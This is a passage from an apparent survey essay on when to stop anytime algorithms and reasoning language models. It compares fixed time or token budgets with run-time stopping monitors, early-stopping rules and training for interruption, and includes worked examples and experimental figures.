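The fixed limit runs the fast problems for twice as long as it should and the slow ones for just over half as long as it should, but it still achieves 91% of the ideal utility. The shortfall is 0.064, equal to the utility lost by waiting 38 seconds.

Checking once during the run is enough to get the full benefit of control. After 55 seconds, a fast problem has reached a quality of 0.98 and a slow one only 0.37. A user who checks then can stop the fast problems and let the slow ones run for 3.2 minutes in total.

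A monitor that checks constantly can still do worse than this user if it relies on a dynamic profile, which predicts improvement from the current quality alone. Suppose engineers build this firm's profile by recording the quality of past runs at regular intervals. Slow runs spend eight times as long at each quality level, so they supply eight ninths of the records, and the profile predicts the same moderate rate of improvement for both kinds of problem. The monitor therefore stops every run at a quality of 0.89, which takes 33 seconds on a fast problem and 4.4 minutes on a slow one. Its average utility is 0.64, so it recovers only about 40% of the utility that the fixed limit loses.

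The figure of 91% also depends on setting the utility of not running the program to zero. If the firm earns an extra 1 for delivering by any route, the same fixed limit achieves 1.62 out of 1.68, or 96%. If the firm has to pay a fee of 0.4 whatever happens, the limit achieves 0.22 out of 0.28, or 77%. The loss is 0.064 in each case. Expressing the loss as an equivalent delay, here 38 seconds, gives a measure that doesn't depend on where zero is set.

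### Answers that arrive all at once

A fixed time limit does much worse when the answer arrives all at once. Suppose an answer worth 1 appears after either one minute or ten, with equal chance, and each minute of running subtracts 0.05 from the net value. Stopping after one minute gives an average of 0.45, and stopping after ten gives 0.50. Stopping when the answer appears gives 0.95 or 0.50 with equal chance, an average of 0.725. The best fixed limit achieves 69% of that, a loss equivalent to 4.5 minutes of waiting.

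All of this loss comes from runs that finish after one minute while the user waits for another nine. The program can avoid it without a sophisticated monitor by returning its answer as soon as it has one. Many programs already treat a time limit as a maximum in this way, so a user who sets a ten-minute limit would get the full 0.725. This works only if the program can recognise the answer. If it produces a series of candidates and can't tell which is correct, a monitor can't either, and 0.50 is the best anyone can do.

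A longer wait can make a fixed time limit optimal again. If the late answer takes 30 minutes instead of ten, the delay outweighs the answer's value, so the monitor stops the run if nothing has appeared by the end of the first minute. A one-minute limit produces the same decisions and the same average of 0.45.

### When the cost of waiting changes

These examples involve uncertainty about the program. Zilberstein distinguishes this from uncertainty about the outside world, which can make a fixed limit wrong even if the program is perfectly predictable.

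Suppose a diagnostic program's quality after t minutes is always 1 − e^(−t), and each minute of delay reduces utility by 0.1. After one minute, half the patients deteriorate, and for them each further minute reduces utility by 0.5. The best fixed limit is 1.2 minutes, which gives an average utility of 0.54. Someone who watches the patient can stop the program at once if the patient deteriorates and otherwise let it run for 2.3 minutes in total. This gives an average of 0.60, so the fixed limit achieves about 90% of the utility possible with monitoring.

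A monitor that tracks only the program's progress does no better than the fixed limit, because it gets no information about the patient. Hansen and Zilberstein extended their framework to cover changes in the environment, but the monitor must then measure those changes and have a model of how they affect utility. A nurse at the bedside may notice first that the patient is getting worse, and needs only a way to interrupt the program.

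### A stopping policy worked out in advance

Looking one step ahead fails when a small improvement has to come before a large one. Hansen and Zilberstein solve this with a monitoring policy, a table that gives a decision to stop or continue for every combination of quality and elapsed time. They compute it by dynamic programming, which means starting with the last moment and working backwards. The value of having an answer of quality q at time t is

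V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) V(q′, t + Δt) }

The first term is the utility of stopping now. The second is the average value of continuing for one more step, Δt, over all the qualities q′ the answer might have by then, assuming the monitor also makes the best decision at every later step. The policy records which term is larger.

Suppose a program starts with an answer of quality 0.4. Each minute, it has an even chance of moving up one level, first to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the maximum. Each minute of running time reduces utility by 0.08, and the user needs the answer by minute 4. The table gives the policy and, in brackets, the expected utility from each point on, excluding the penalty for time already spent.

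| Current quality | At the start | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Continue (0.51) | Continue (0.48) | Continue (0.43) | Stop (0.40) |
| 0.5 | – | Continue (0.71) | Continue (0.68) | Continue (0.62) |
| 0.9 | – | – | Stop (0.90) | Stop (0.90) |

The calculation starts in the last column. At a quality of 0.4 after three minutes, continuing for another minute is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.37, less than the current 0.40, so the monitor should stop the program. At a quality of 0.5, the chance of reaching 0.9 makes the last minute worthwhile. One column to the left, a program still at 0.4 has time for two improvements. Continuing is worth 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.43, so the monitor should let it continue.

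A monitor that looks only one step ahead stops immediately, for a utility of 0.40, because the expected utility after one more step is only 0.37. The best fixed limit, four minutes, gives an average utility of 0.45, and the full policy averages 0.51. A user with a timer therefore does better than the one-step monitor and gets 88% of the utility of the best possible monitor.

The user can get even closer to the full policy's utility by adding a quality target to the time limit. The instruction "stop at quality 0.9, or after four minutes" achieves over 99% of that utility. It differs from the policy in only one cell, where quality is still 0.4 after three minutes. Like the policy, it requires recognisable quality.

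Hansen and Zilberstein proved that their policy is optimal if checking uses no resources and the chances of improvement depend only on the current quality. The work of computing the policy grows with the number of time steps times the square of the number of quality levels, so a table of 20 levels by 20 time steps takes about 8,000 small calculations. The table is computed before the run, and the monitor then only looks up the right cell. A program can use the table without any general ability to plan, and a person could follow it just as well if the computation is slow.

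### When checking has a cost

Measuring quality can take computing time, and a person who checks has to stop doing something else. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore also describe a policy for when each check carries a fixed penalty. Each cell in this policy specifies how long to run and whether to then check the quality or stop without checking.

In the example above, a single check after three minutes raises the average utility from 0.45 to 0.49, about two thirds of the gain from checking every minute. If a check reduces utility by more than 0.044, equivalent to about 33 seconds of delay, the best policy is to set the four-minute limit and run without checking.

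In *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, Carlin and Zilberstein (2011) computed policies of this kind for two simulated rovers. Each rover plans which rocks to sample, and if either stops planning, both must act. The profile came from 10,000 practice runs and had five quality levels and six time steps. In the case they tabulate, the penalty for a check is a quarter of the penalty for a time step.

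Each rover's policy was first chosen as if the other rover would keep planning and never stop. The resulting table contains no checks. For the lowest quality at the first step, its entry is to run four more steps and then stop, which is a fixed allocation. When the two policies were optimised together, both rovers checked their answers during the run. One runs for three steps and then checks. It stops if the answer has reached the top quality level, and otherwise usually runs for one more step before checking again. The other rover checks after its first step.

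The joint policy is harder to compute. Carlin and Zilberstein proved that finding the best one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Solving their small rover problem took only a few seconds.

They also varied the penalty for time. When it is very small, both rovers should plan until the end, and when it is very large, they should stop at once. No check would change the decision in either case, so a user could choose the running time in advance without losing anything. Monitoring helps only between these extremes, and that range narrows as the penalty for each check grows.

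### How well do monitors do in experiments?

In 2018, Svegliato and colleagues tested four monitors and chose penalties for delay from the range where the stopping decision matters. Two monitors used the method described earlier, which forecasts later answers by fitting a curve to the current run. The other two used Hansen and Zilberstein's methods, with a profile compiled from past runs. In each pair, one monitor looked one step ahead and the other looked further, so it would continue through a period without improvement if it predicted enough improvement later.

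The main test used the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, which shortens a tour by exchanging parts of it. The test covered 50 maps of each size, from 50 to 90 cities. Utility was αq − e^(βt), where q is quality, t is time, α sets the weight given to quality, and β sets how quickly the penalty for delay grows. The loss is the percentage of utility forgone because a monitor did not stop the run at the best moment.

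In 2020, *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Planning*, by Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein, replaced the forecast with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. After each step, their monitor either stops or continues, and its reward for continuing is the resulting change in utility. It started with random decisions and trained on 5,000 problems. One version learned a separate value for each combination of quality and time, while another fitted a smooth function across all of them. They again compared the results with Hansen and Zilberstein's far-sighted policy, this time using a profile from 2,000 problems.

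| Monitor | Loss in 2018, 50–90 cities | Loss in 2020, 40–90 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, forecast from the current run | 1.1–1.6% | – |
| Far-sighted, compiled profile | 1.8–3.7% | 9.0–15.3% |
| One step ahead, forecast from the current run | 14–37% | – |
| One step ahead, compiled profile | 34–57% | – |
| Learned, smooth function | – | 2.3–6.8% |
| Learned, separate values | – | 8.6–26.4% |

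The one-step monitors did badly on these maps because the tour often stays the same for a while before it improves again. The penalty for time in these tests is convex, so the theorem's other condition, concave quality, must fail. Frequent checks probably make this worse, since the tour will often not improve in the next tenth of a second even when it would in the next ten seconds. A person who checked once a minute would be less likely to stop for that reason.

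On other problems, looking one step ahead worked nearly as well as looking further ahead. When Svegliato and colleagues used the current run to forecast results in factory scheduling and in assigning facilities to locations, the one-step monitor's utility was within about 5% of the far-sighted monitor's. For a simulated robot planning a path that was unlikely to hit obstacles, the planner improves in the smooth, concave way that the theorem requires. On an office map, the one-step monitor scored 85.6 and the far-sighted one 88.4.

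The profile-based monitors did much worse with the robot. On a map of a small mine, Hansen and Zilberstein's far-sighted policy scored 56, compared with 88 for the far-sighted monitor that used the current run. The policy is provably optimal, but the proof assumes an accurate profile. Svegliato and colleagues attribute the gap to the large differences between individual problems, which the profile averages out. A fixed limit calculated from the same profile might have done poorly for the same reason.

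The profile-based policy's losses on travelling-salesman problems are also hard to reconcile. The policy lost at most 4% in 2018 but at least 9% in 2020, although the heuristic, the form of the utility function and most of the map sizes were the same. Different values of α and β, which neither paper reports, could explain much of the change, as could a different profile or computer. The percentages also depend on where zero lies on the utility scale, because even the first tour has some value. If the first tour had a utility of 80 and the best stopping point a utility of 100, a 4% loss would be a fifth of the utility gained by improving on the first tour.

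The learned monitor with a smooth function beat the compiled policy on every problem in the 2020 tests. The version with separate values did worse than the compiled policy on most map sizes and all the scheduling problems, probably because it had to learn about each combination of quality and time separately. When Svegliato and colleagues changed the number of cities, the smooth version adapted within 1,000 problems.

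Both papers state that monitoring works better than fixed allocation, but their experiments compare monitors only with other monitors. A loss of 1% therefore doesn't show how much monitoring improves on a fixed limit, which might have lost 5% or 40% on the same maps. The monitors also received the exact utility function, including the cost of time. A fair test of timing would base the user's limit on the same function, and would leave how well people judge the cost of time as a separate question.

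Larson and Sandholm's experiments, described earlier, provide more direct evidence. Fixed times did well in factory scheduling but sometimes much worse in routing. The experiments compared them with the best stopping time in hindsight, which no monitor can be sure of matching, so fixed times would do somewhat better in a comparison with a real monitor. Still, the routing result shows that the loss can be large on realistic problems.

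### A setting chosen in advance can beat a monitor

*Heuristic Search When Time Matters* (Burns, Ruml and Do, 2013) compares run-time monitoring with choosing before the run how thoroughly to search, rather than how many minutes to spend. Its utility function is the negative of a weighted sum of path cost and search time, so a user only has to say how much time a given saving in path cost is worth.

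For monitoring, they combined Hansen and Zilberstein's policy with ARA*, the path planner that finds a path quickly and then repairs it. They compiled a profile from 1,000 practice problems of each type. The alternative was weighted A*, which, like a single round of ARA*, searches with one value of ε and stops at the first path it finds. For each trade-off between cost and time, they tried eight values of ε from 1.1 to 10 on practice problems and kept the one with the highest average utility.

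Burns and colleagues tested both methods, the preset value and the monitor, on sliding tiles, stacks of 50 pancakes, a platform video game and large grid maps. The monitor often did best on the grids when the user wanted a path quickly, but at other trade-offs it did much worse in some of the tests. They recommend the preset value as simpler and more robust when representative practice problems are available.

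Judged in hindsight, the monitor often stopped at the best path that ARA* had produced, or close to it, so its timing wasn't the problem. But ARA* produces the same series of paths whether or not the user is in a hurry, and it can spend a long time on paths that this user will never want. A monitor that can only stop the program can't prevent this. In these tests, choosing a suitable search beforehand mattered more than deciding when to stop an unsuitable one.

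This result doesn't show that a fixed number of minutes would have done as well, because weighted A* stops when it finds a path. With the same setting, it finishes an easy problem sooner than a hard one. It shares this advantage with the program in the earlier example that returns its answer as soon as it appears. The user, or a programmer on the user's behalf, chooses the standard in advance, and the program runs until it meets that standard.

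Burns and colleagues also tested Bugsy, a search program of their own that takes the user's trade-off into account each time it chooses which position to explore. It needs no practice problems, and it did better than both methods on the sliding tiles and the platform game. Bugsy controls much more of its computation than a program with a time limit, but the user still has to set the trade-off.

A much simpler rule works when the goal is to minimize the total time spent planning and carrying out the plan. The user tells the program to stop planning once it has planned for as long as its current plan would take to execute. Suppose a robot has planned for ten seconds and now has a plan that takes ten seconds, for a total of 20. If it had stopped earlier, its plan would have taken at least ten seconds, because plans only get shorter as planning continues. If it stopped later, it would have spent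 more than ten seconds planning. Either way, the total would be at least ten seconds, so the rule never takes more than twice the shortest possible time.

The rule comes from Shekhar and Dutta (1989). In a small experiment by Burns and colleagues, the dynamic-programming policy did better than the rule. But the rule needs no performance profile, and a user can set it once for problems of very different difficulty. A fixed limit in minutes works least well on such a mix of problems.

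## Do reasoning language models behave like anytime algorithms?

People give a similar mix of easy and hard problems to reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of intermediate reasoning, called a trace, before their answer. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) found that traces from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B averaged 932 tokens on school arithmetic problems and 4,943 on graduate-level science questions. Users pay for these tokens and wait while the model writes them, so it matters whether they can get a good answer before the trace ends.

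### Cutting the reasoning short

A reasoning model writes its trace, then a marker that closes the reasoning, then its reply. To find out what the model would answer after 500 tokens of reasoning, a program takes the question and the first 500 tokens of the trace, adds the closing marker and the words "Final answer:", and lets the model continue. The program can do this on a copy, without interrupting the original trace.

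In an example from Dong and colleagues, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and gave these forced answers during that reasoning.

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

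The correct answer is 109. The early answer of 99 is Allen's present age, so the last step was missing. The answer was right from 512 tokens on, and the second half of the trace only confirmed it.

In a single run like this, the answer jumps between wrong and right, but averaging over many problems gives a smoother curve of accuracy against tokens. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) ran a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. They capped the number of tokens and forced an answer whenever the model reached the cap.

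| Limit (tokens) | Average tokens used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 2,314 | 80.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,115 | 87.7% |
| 8,192 | 4,172 | 92.9% |
| 16,384 | 4,829 | 95.2% |

This is a performance profile with diminishing returns, and a user can use it to choose a sensible limit. But the user cannot recognise the quality of an answer during the run. Someone who stops the age problem after 256 tokens sees the answer 112, with no sign that it is wrong.

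### Unexpected stops and announced budgets

A program that cuts off the reasoning trace without warning uses the model as an interruptible algorithm, whereas a user who states the budget in advance uses it as a contract algorithm, because the model can then fit its reasoning to the budget. The simplest way to state the budget is in the prompt. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) includes the prompt "You may think for up to [B] tokens" among its test conditions. The effort settings of commercial models also state a budget in advance, though a setting like "high" doesn't give a number.

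The limits in the table above are a mixed case. The experimenters fixed them in advance, which for a user would be a fixed allocation, but the model had no information about them, so it was stopped without notice and couldn't shorten its reasoning to fit.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* that users of an interruptible model can raise the budget step by step and reuse the reasoning already done. If the answer after 2,000 tokens is unsatisfactory, the user can let the same trace continue to 4,000. The extra computation is one discarded answer, which may be a handful of tokens for a mathematics problem. The run doesn't have to restart with a larger budget, so it avoids the factor of four for converting a contract algorithm into an interruptible one.

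### What happens when someone interrupts

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested five families of open-weight models, mainly Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. They used school arithmetic, MATH-500, recent programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the 2024 and 2025 exams from AIME, a difficult American school competition. For each problem they recorded a complete trace and then cut it at points from 10% to 90% of its length.

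At each cut they tried two kinds of interruption. A hard interrupt closed the reasoning, and a stricter version also required an immediate answer in a set format. A soft interrupt asked the model to answer faster but let it keep reasoning.

Accuracy mostly rose when hard interrupts came later, as it should for an anytime algorithm. The exceptions were Magistral on AIME and on programming, where some interrupted runs did slightly better than complete ones.

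But cutting each reasoning trace at a percentage of its full length probably makes the curve look better than a user could expect. A 30% cut gives a hard problem more tokens than an easy one, and a user with a timer can't do that without knowing the full length in advance. Wu and colleagues also cut at fixed numbers of tokens and found consistent trends, so the curve's general shape doesn't depend on this choice.

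A more serious problem is that a hard interrupt may not stop the reasoning. After early cuts on AIME and programming problems, the answers were sometimes ten times as long as normal because the model kept reasoning in its answer. Suppose a full trace would take 10,000 tokens and the answer 500. Stopping at 30% saves 7,000 tokens of reasoning, but an answer ten times as long adds 4,500, so the user saves only 2,500. Charts that count only the tokens in the trace leave out these extra answer tokens.

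The strict answer format made replies in mathematics shorter but less accurate. It had little effect in programming, because the reasoning moved into the code comments. Limiting answer length doesn't help much in programming either. An answer that is a number or a letter fits into 20 tokens, but the first 20 tokens of a program may contain only import lines and a function name.

How often the reasoning continues depends a lot on the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, searched forced answers for signs of it, such as "wait" or a reopened reasoning block. They found such signs in nearly half of the early stops with Qwen3.5-4B and in almost none with GPT-OSS-20B. (A word search will miss reasoning that doesn't use those words.)

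In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less after a soft interrupt, which asks the model to hurry, while Magistral's output hardly changed. Accuracy held up on the easy tasks but fell by up to 30% on AIME and programming problems. Much of the loss came from runs in which the model ended its reasoning almost immediately, using less than 1% of the space it had left. When the request came 90% of the way through the trace, the model sometimes wrote more than it would have without the request, because it spent tokens responding to it. Waiting is better at that point, but users usually can't tell how close the model is to finishing.

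Prompting for terse reasoning from the start didn't fix either problem. With one such method, Chain of Draft, Qwen3-8B's programming answers were still more than six times their normal length after a hard interrupt at 30%. On AIME, the model closed its reasoning abruptly after 13.1% of requests to hurry at the same point, compared with 3.8% for ordinary reasoning.

Wu and colleagues couldn't run these tests properly on closed models, because the companies' interfaces don't let a user interrupt the reasoning and resume from that point. They approximated the tests by having GPT-5.4-Mini write its reasoning inside its answer, but they don't consider this a faithful substitute. The strongest commercial models may respond to a sudden stop better or worse than the open ones.

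### When more reasoning loses the right answer

Unlike a route planner, a reasoning model cannot reliably identify the best of its answers so far, and later reasoning sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often this happens by taking each correct forced answer and counting how many forced answers from later points in the same trace were wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B the rate was 0.8% on AIME problems but 13.3% on graduate-level science questions. The highest rate for any model, 20.6%, was on a test of factual accuracy. In one trace on a multiple-choice question, the model first identified two options as correct, then raised a possible exception for trade secrets and kept only one. Its forced answers got worse and stayed worse.

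Some of these reversals happen by chance, because the models choose their words partly at random. To measure how much chance contributes, the same team generated eight answers at each of many randomly chosen points. The drops in accuracy were on average 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would explain. This effect is small, and the average curve still rises, but a user who lets a particular run continue takes a small risk of a worse answer along with the likely benefit.

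### Training a model for interruption

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on the final answer. A trace that reaches the right answer after 7,000 tokens then earns the same reward as one that gets there after 3,000. Qi and colleagues changed this in a training method called AnytimeReasoner. It cuts each trace at several budgets, forces answers at every cut and rewards the correct ones. The quantity it maximises is

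J = E[ Σ_j P_j · r(x, z_≤b_j) ]

Here x is a question, z is the trace the model writes for it, and z_≤b_j is the part of z within the budget b_j. P_j is the probability of that budget, and r is the expected reward for an answer based only on z_≤b_j. E is the average over questions and traces.

Suppose the budgets are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, each with probability one quarter. A trace that reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens and keeps it is correct at three of the four budgets, so its expected reward is 0.75. A trace that takes 7,000 tokens has an expected reward of 0.25. The model therefore learns to reach correct answers sooner, without a separate penalty for length.

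The method also assigns credit to different parts of a trace by comparing the rewards at later cuts with those at earlier cuts of the same trace, and with the average for eight traces on the same question. If the answer was already right at 4,000 tokens, the reasoning after that gets little credit for a right answer at 6,000.

Qi and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They compared the result with that of GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final answer. The figures are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

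| Training | Accuracy averaged over 32 budgets up to 8,000 tokens | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning rewarded equally at four budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

AnytimeReasoner scored three points higher than GRPO on average across budgets, and it also did better at full length. The version in the third row kept nearly two of those points without rewarding the reasoning for early success. It was still trained to answer from cut traces, and it used the more precise credit assignment. So a good part of being interruptible seems to be a separate skill of getting the best answer out of unfinished reasoning.

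The paper also proves that the objective is a lower bound on ordinary accuracy, so raising the objective should also help accuracy. The proof assumes a perfect answering stage, which never does worse with more reasoning. Real models sometimes lose a correct answer when they reason for longer, but full-length accuracy improved anyway.

Two papers from 2026 build on this work. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues change the prompt rather than the model's weights. They generate 64 traces for a task, cut them at the same lengths, and find pairs in which one cut trace led to a much better answer than the other. They show the model these pairs as examples before it starts a new problem. Cutting finished text and asking for an answer in a new request only simulates an interruption, but it let them include closed models such as GPT-4.1.

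In their trip-planning task, they score a plan by the share of the requirements it meets. A plan that meets only some of them still earns credit, so the task is closer to the problems for which people first designed anytime algorithms. They summarise each model by an Anytime Index, the area under its quality curve as a percentage of the area it would have at the best score any method reached. Averaged over trip planning, AIME and science questions, the index rose for all seven models, by 1 to 4 points for six of them and from 54.7 to 65.8 for GPT-OSS-120B.

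However, the index does not reflect drops in accuracy, because at each budget it counts the best average score up to that point. With ordinary prompting, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 43.5% on the science questions over all budgets and only 28.4% at the largest, yet its index was 58.2. A user who knew the profile could choose one of the better, smaller budgets, but someone who stopped the model at an unpredictable moment would do worse than the index suggests.

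Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, return to an announced budget. They feed the token budget into the network itself and, during training, give larger budgets to the kinds of problem the model still fails. On competition mathematics, their model scored 52.7% with 512 tokens, compared with 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner, and 71.8% with 4,096 tokens, compared with 70.1%. When they added their changes one at a time, the step that fed in the budget raised the score at 1,024 tokens by 1.6 points. That step also merged two training stages, so announcing the budget may account for only part of the gain.

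These results warrant some caution. The headline improvement of 8.3 points is a difference of two problems out of the 24 from AIME, and Rahman and colleagues at one point describe a score of 61.5% as surpassing one of 62.4%.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

A fixed budget sets the same limit for every question, while an early-stopping rule ends each trace when there are signs that the answer won't change. Some rules make the model give trial answers and stop when it assigns one of them a high enough probability. Others wait until several trial answers in a row agree. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) found that stopping rules matched or beat full reasoning on an easy question-answering task, with far fewer tokens.

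Settle, the method of Brown and colleagues, builds the stopping rule into the model. It takes complete traces, forces an answer at up to 40 points in each, and finds the first point after which the answer no longer changes. It then trains the model to write the closing marker after that point and not before, while a penalty keeps the rest of its output close to the original model's. The method compares the model's answers only with each other, so a trace also counts as finished when it has settled on a wrong answer that further reasoning wouldn't have corrected.

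Settle answered more problems correctly than a fixed token limit did at nearly the same average token use. With a limit of 2,560 tokens, the original model used 2,314 tokens on average and got 80.8% of the MATH-500 problems right. One version of Settle used 2,356 and got 93.7% right, so the fixed limit led to about three times as many wrong answers. A more cautious version of Settle got 94.7% right with 2,904 tokens, while the original model with a limit of 4,096 got 87.7% right with 3,115. Full reasoning reached 95.2% but used 4,829 tokens.

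A limit does so badly here because it removes the wrong tokens. Suppose the answer to an easy problem settles after 500 tokens but the trace runs to 2,000, and the answer to a hard one settles after 5,000 in a trace of 6,000. Stopping each trace when its answer settles takes 2,750 tokens on average and gets both right. A limit of 3,500 tokens uses the same average, but it removes none of the 1,500 unnecessary tokens on the easy problem and cuts off the hard one before its answer settles. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, 88% of traces reached a correct answer early and kept it, typically after a fifth of their length.

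There is less evidence from other kinds of tasks. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a learned stopping rule on agents, including some in a simulated online shop. The rule had a higher success rate than fixed budgets in most comparisons, but two other stopping rules beat fixed budgets only with some models.

### Where a fixed budget does as well

Dong and colleagues instead held the share of lost questions constant and compared how many tokens each approach saves. They counted a question as lost if the model answered it correctly with full reasoning but not with shortened reasoning. Using questions with known answers, they chose the fixed budget and the learned rule that used the fewest tokens among those they could certify, with 95% confidence, as losing at most 5% of questions. The learned rule uses trial answers, the model's confidence in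 them and how long they have stayed the same.

| Questions and model | Tokens saved by a fixed budget | Tokens saved by the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| Graduate-level science, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| Mixed academic subjects, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Average of all 15 combinations tested | 20.5% | 22.7% |

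On average, they perform about equally well. Rules based on a single signal, such as confidence, did worse than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. The signal is sometimes strong even when the answer is wrong, so the rule has to be very strict to keep its losses below 5%, and then it rarely stops early.

The fixed budget did well on the mixed academic questions partly because the model would have got many of them wrong anyway. Cutting those traces short loses no correct answers, and the fixed budget cuts every one that exceeds it. The model also made many mistakes on the graduate-level science questions, but some correct answers came very late, so the budget had to be long.

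Checking also costs money if a company charges for rereading the trace each time. When rereading a token cost a quarter as much as writing one, the fixed budget beat in every combination a learned rule that could check up to 14 times. A fixed budget also shortens the longest waits most, which matters to a user with a deadline. On the mixed academic questions with Qwen3-8B, nine out of ten replies arrived within 48 seconds under the fixed budget, 63 seconds under the learned rule and 139 seconds with full reasoning.

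Neither approach is safe on questions unlike those used to set it up. When Dong and colleagues applied the budget they had chosen for school arithmetic to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, it lost 22.6% of the questions, and the learned rule lost 21.6%. Whoever sets the budget needs a profile for the right kind of problem, even with an adaptive rule.

### How much does an outside budget give up?

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. Dong and colleagues allowed few losses, so on competition mathematics their budgets cut only the longer traces, where a limit does little harm. Brown and colleagues halved the average computation, so a limit had to end many traces before they reached an answer. They also worked mainly on mathematics, where learned stopping did best in the other study with the same family of models.

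The loss can also be expressed as utility, where a correct answer adds 1 and every 1,000 tokens subtracts a fixed amount. The table applies this to the MATH-500 figures, using the best of the four limits listed earlier. It also includes DEER, a rule that stops an unmodified model when its confidence in a trial answer is high enough. DEER's token count includes the trial answers.

| Cost of 1,000 tokens | Best fixed limit | DEER | Settle | Fixed limit as a share of Settle |
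|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 88% |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 82% |

In mathematics, a user who sets a fixed budget gives up little when tokens are cheap, because the limit can be generous, but the loss approaches a fifth when tokens are expensive. On the mixed academic questions, the fixed budget would probably be the better choice by the same calculation, at least for a user who can accept only a few lost answers.

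In this table, DEER recovers about 68% to 88% of the loss caused by the token limit, and it works from outside the model. The user chooses a confidence level instead of a number of tokens, much as users of weighted A* chose a standard for the path and let the program run until it met that standard.

A better stopping rule might widen the gap. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping methods with an ideal that picks, in hindsight, the smallest of twelve budgets that gives a correct answer. For GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics and science, this ideal scored 89.4%, full reasoning 82.4% and DEER 77.3%. But the ideal is generous, because it gets up to twelve attempts at each question and is marked correct if any of them succeeds. On yes-or-no questions, a program that guessed at random for each budget would almost always be right at least once. In some of the tests, the best choice was to answer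 without reasoning. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4% when it answered directly and 46.5% with DEER, which used more tokens.

A user can set a token limit for a model that also stops by itself, and most runs then end well before the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens on MATH-500, the original Qwen3-4B got 92.9% right and used 4,172 tokens on average. Under the same limit, the version trained with Settle got 92.8% right and used 2,650.

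## Can users make the stopping decision well?

Svegliato and colleagues gave their monitors the exact utility lost with every second of delay. Outside an experiment, a person has to supply that number, and they may misjudge it, be busy with something else or never open the settings.

### What the user knows and what the program can measure

The user knows what the answer is for, how urgent it is and what else they could use the time for. The program can measure how fast its answer has been improving and forecast how much better it will get. A good stopping decision needs both kinds of information, so the program has to show the user its measurements and forecast. A useful display for the dispatcher whose delivery plan costs €10,400 might have four lines.

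| On the display | Example | What the dispatcher can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Current answer | A plan that costs €10,400 | Whether the plan is usable as it stands |
| Bound | No plan can cost less than €10,000 | Waiting can't save more than €400 |
| Recent improvement | €30 saved in the last ten minutes | Whether the solver is still making progress |
| Predicted gain | About €20 in the next ten minutes | What waiting will probably bring |

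If the drivers are already waiting, at a cost of €3 a minute, ten more minutes of computing cost €30 and save €20, so the dispatcher should stop the solver. If loading the vans will take another fifteen minutes anyway, the ten minutes cost nothing. The solver's figures are identical in both cases, so a monitor that uses only those figures would make the same decision in both. The dispatcher may also notice that the plan sends a van down a street that is closed for a market, and should then stop the solver and correct the map, whatever further savings are forecast.

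The display should give the gain in units the user cares about, such as euros, because a user who sees "0.2% better" still has to convert it. The monitor that Grass and Zilberstein built in 1995 goes further and shows the expected utility alongside the current quality and the performance profiles. It can show expected utility only because the user has already supplied a time-dependent utility function.

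A reasoning model has no bound to show, but its display could show the latest trial answer, how long that answer has stayed the same and how confident the model is in it. Users of AI agents often have only a running record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which is a poor substitute. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents regularly. Ten of them often watched the agent work, and one had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder. But most found the record illegible, and one regularly missed the end of a run while watching for it. The paper also cites earlier research which found that visible signs of computation can make people think better of a result, whether or not it is better.

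### The cost of looking

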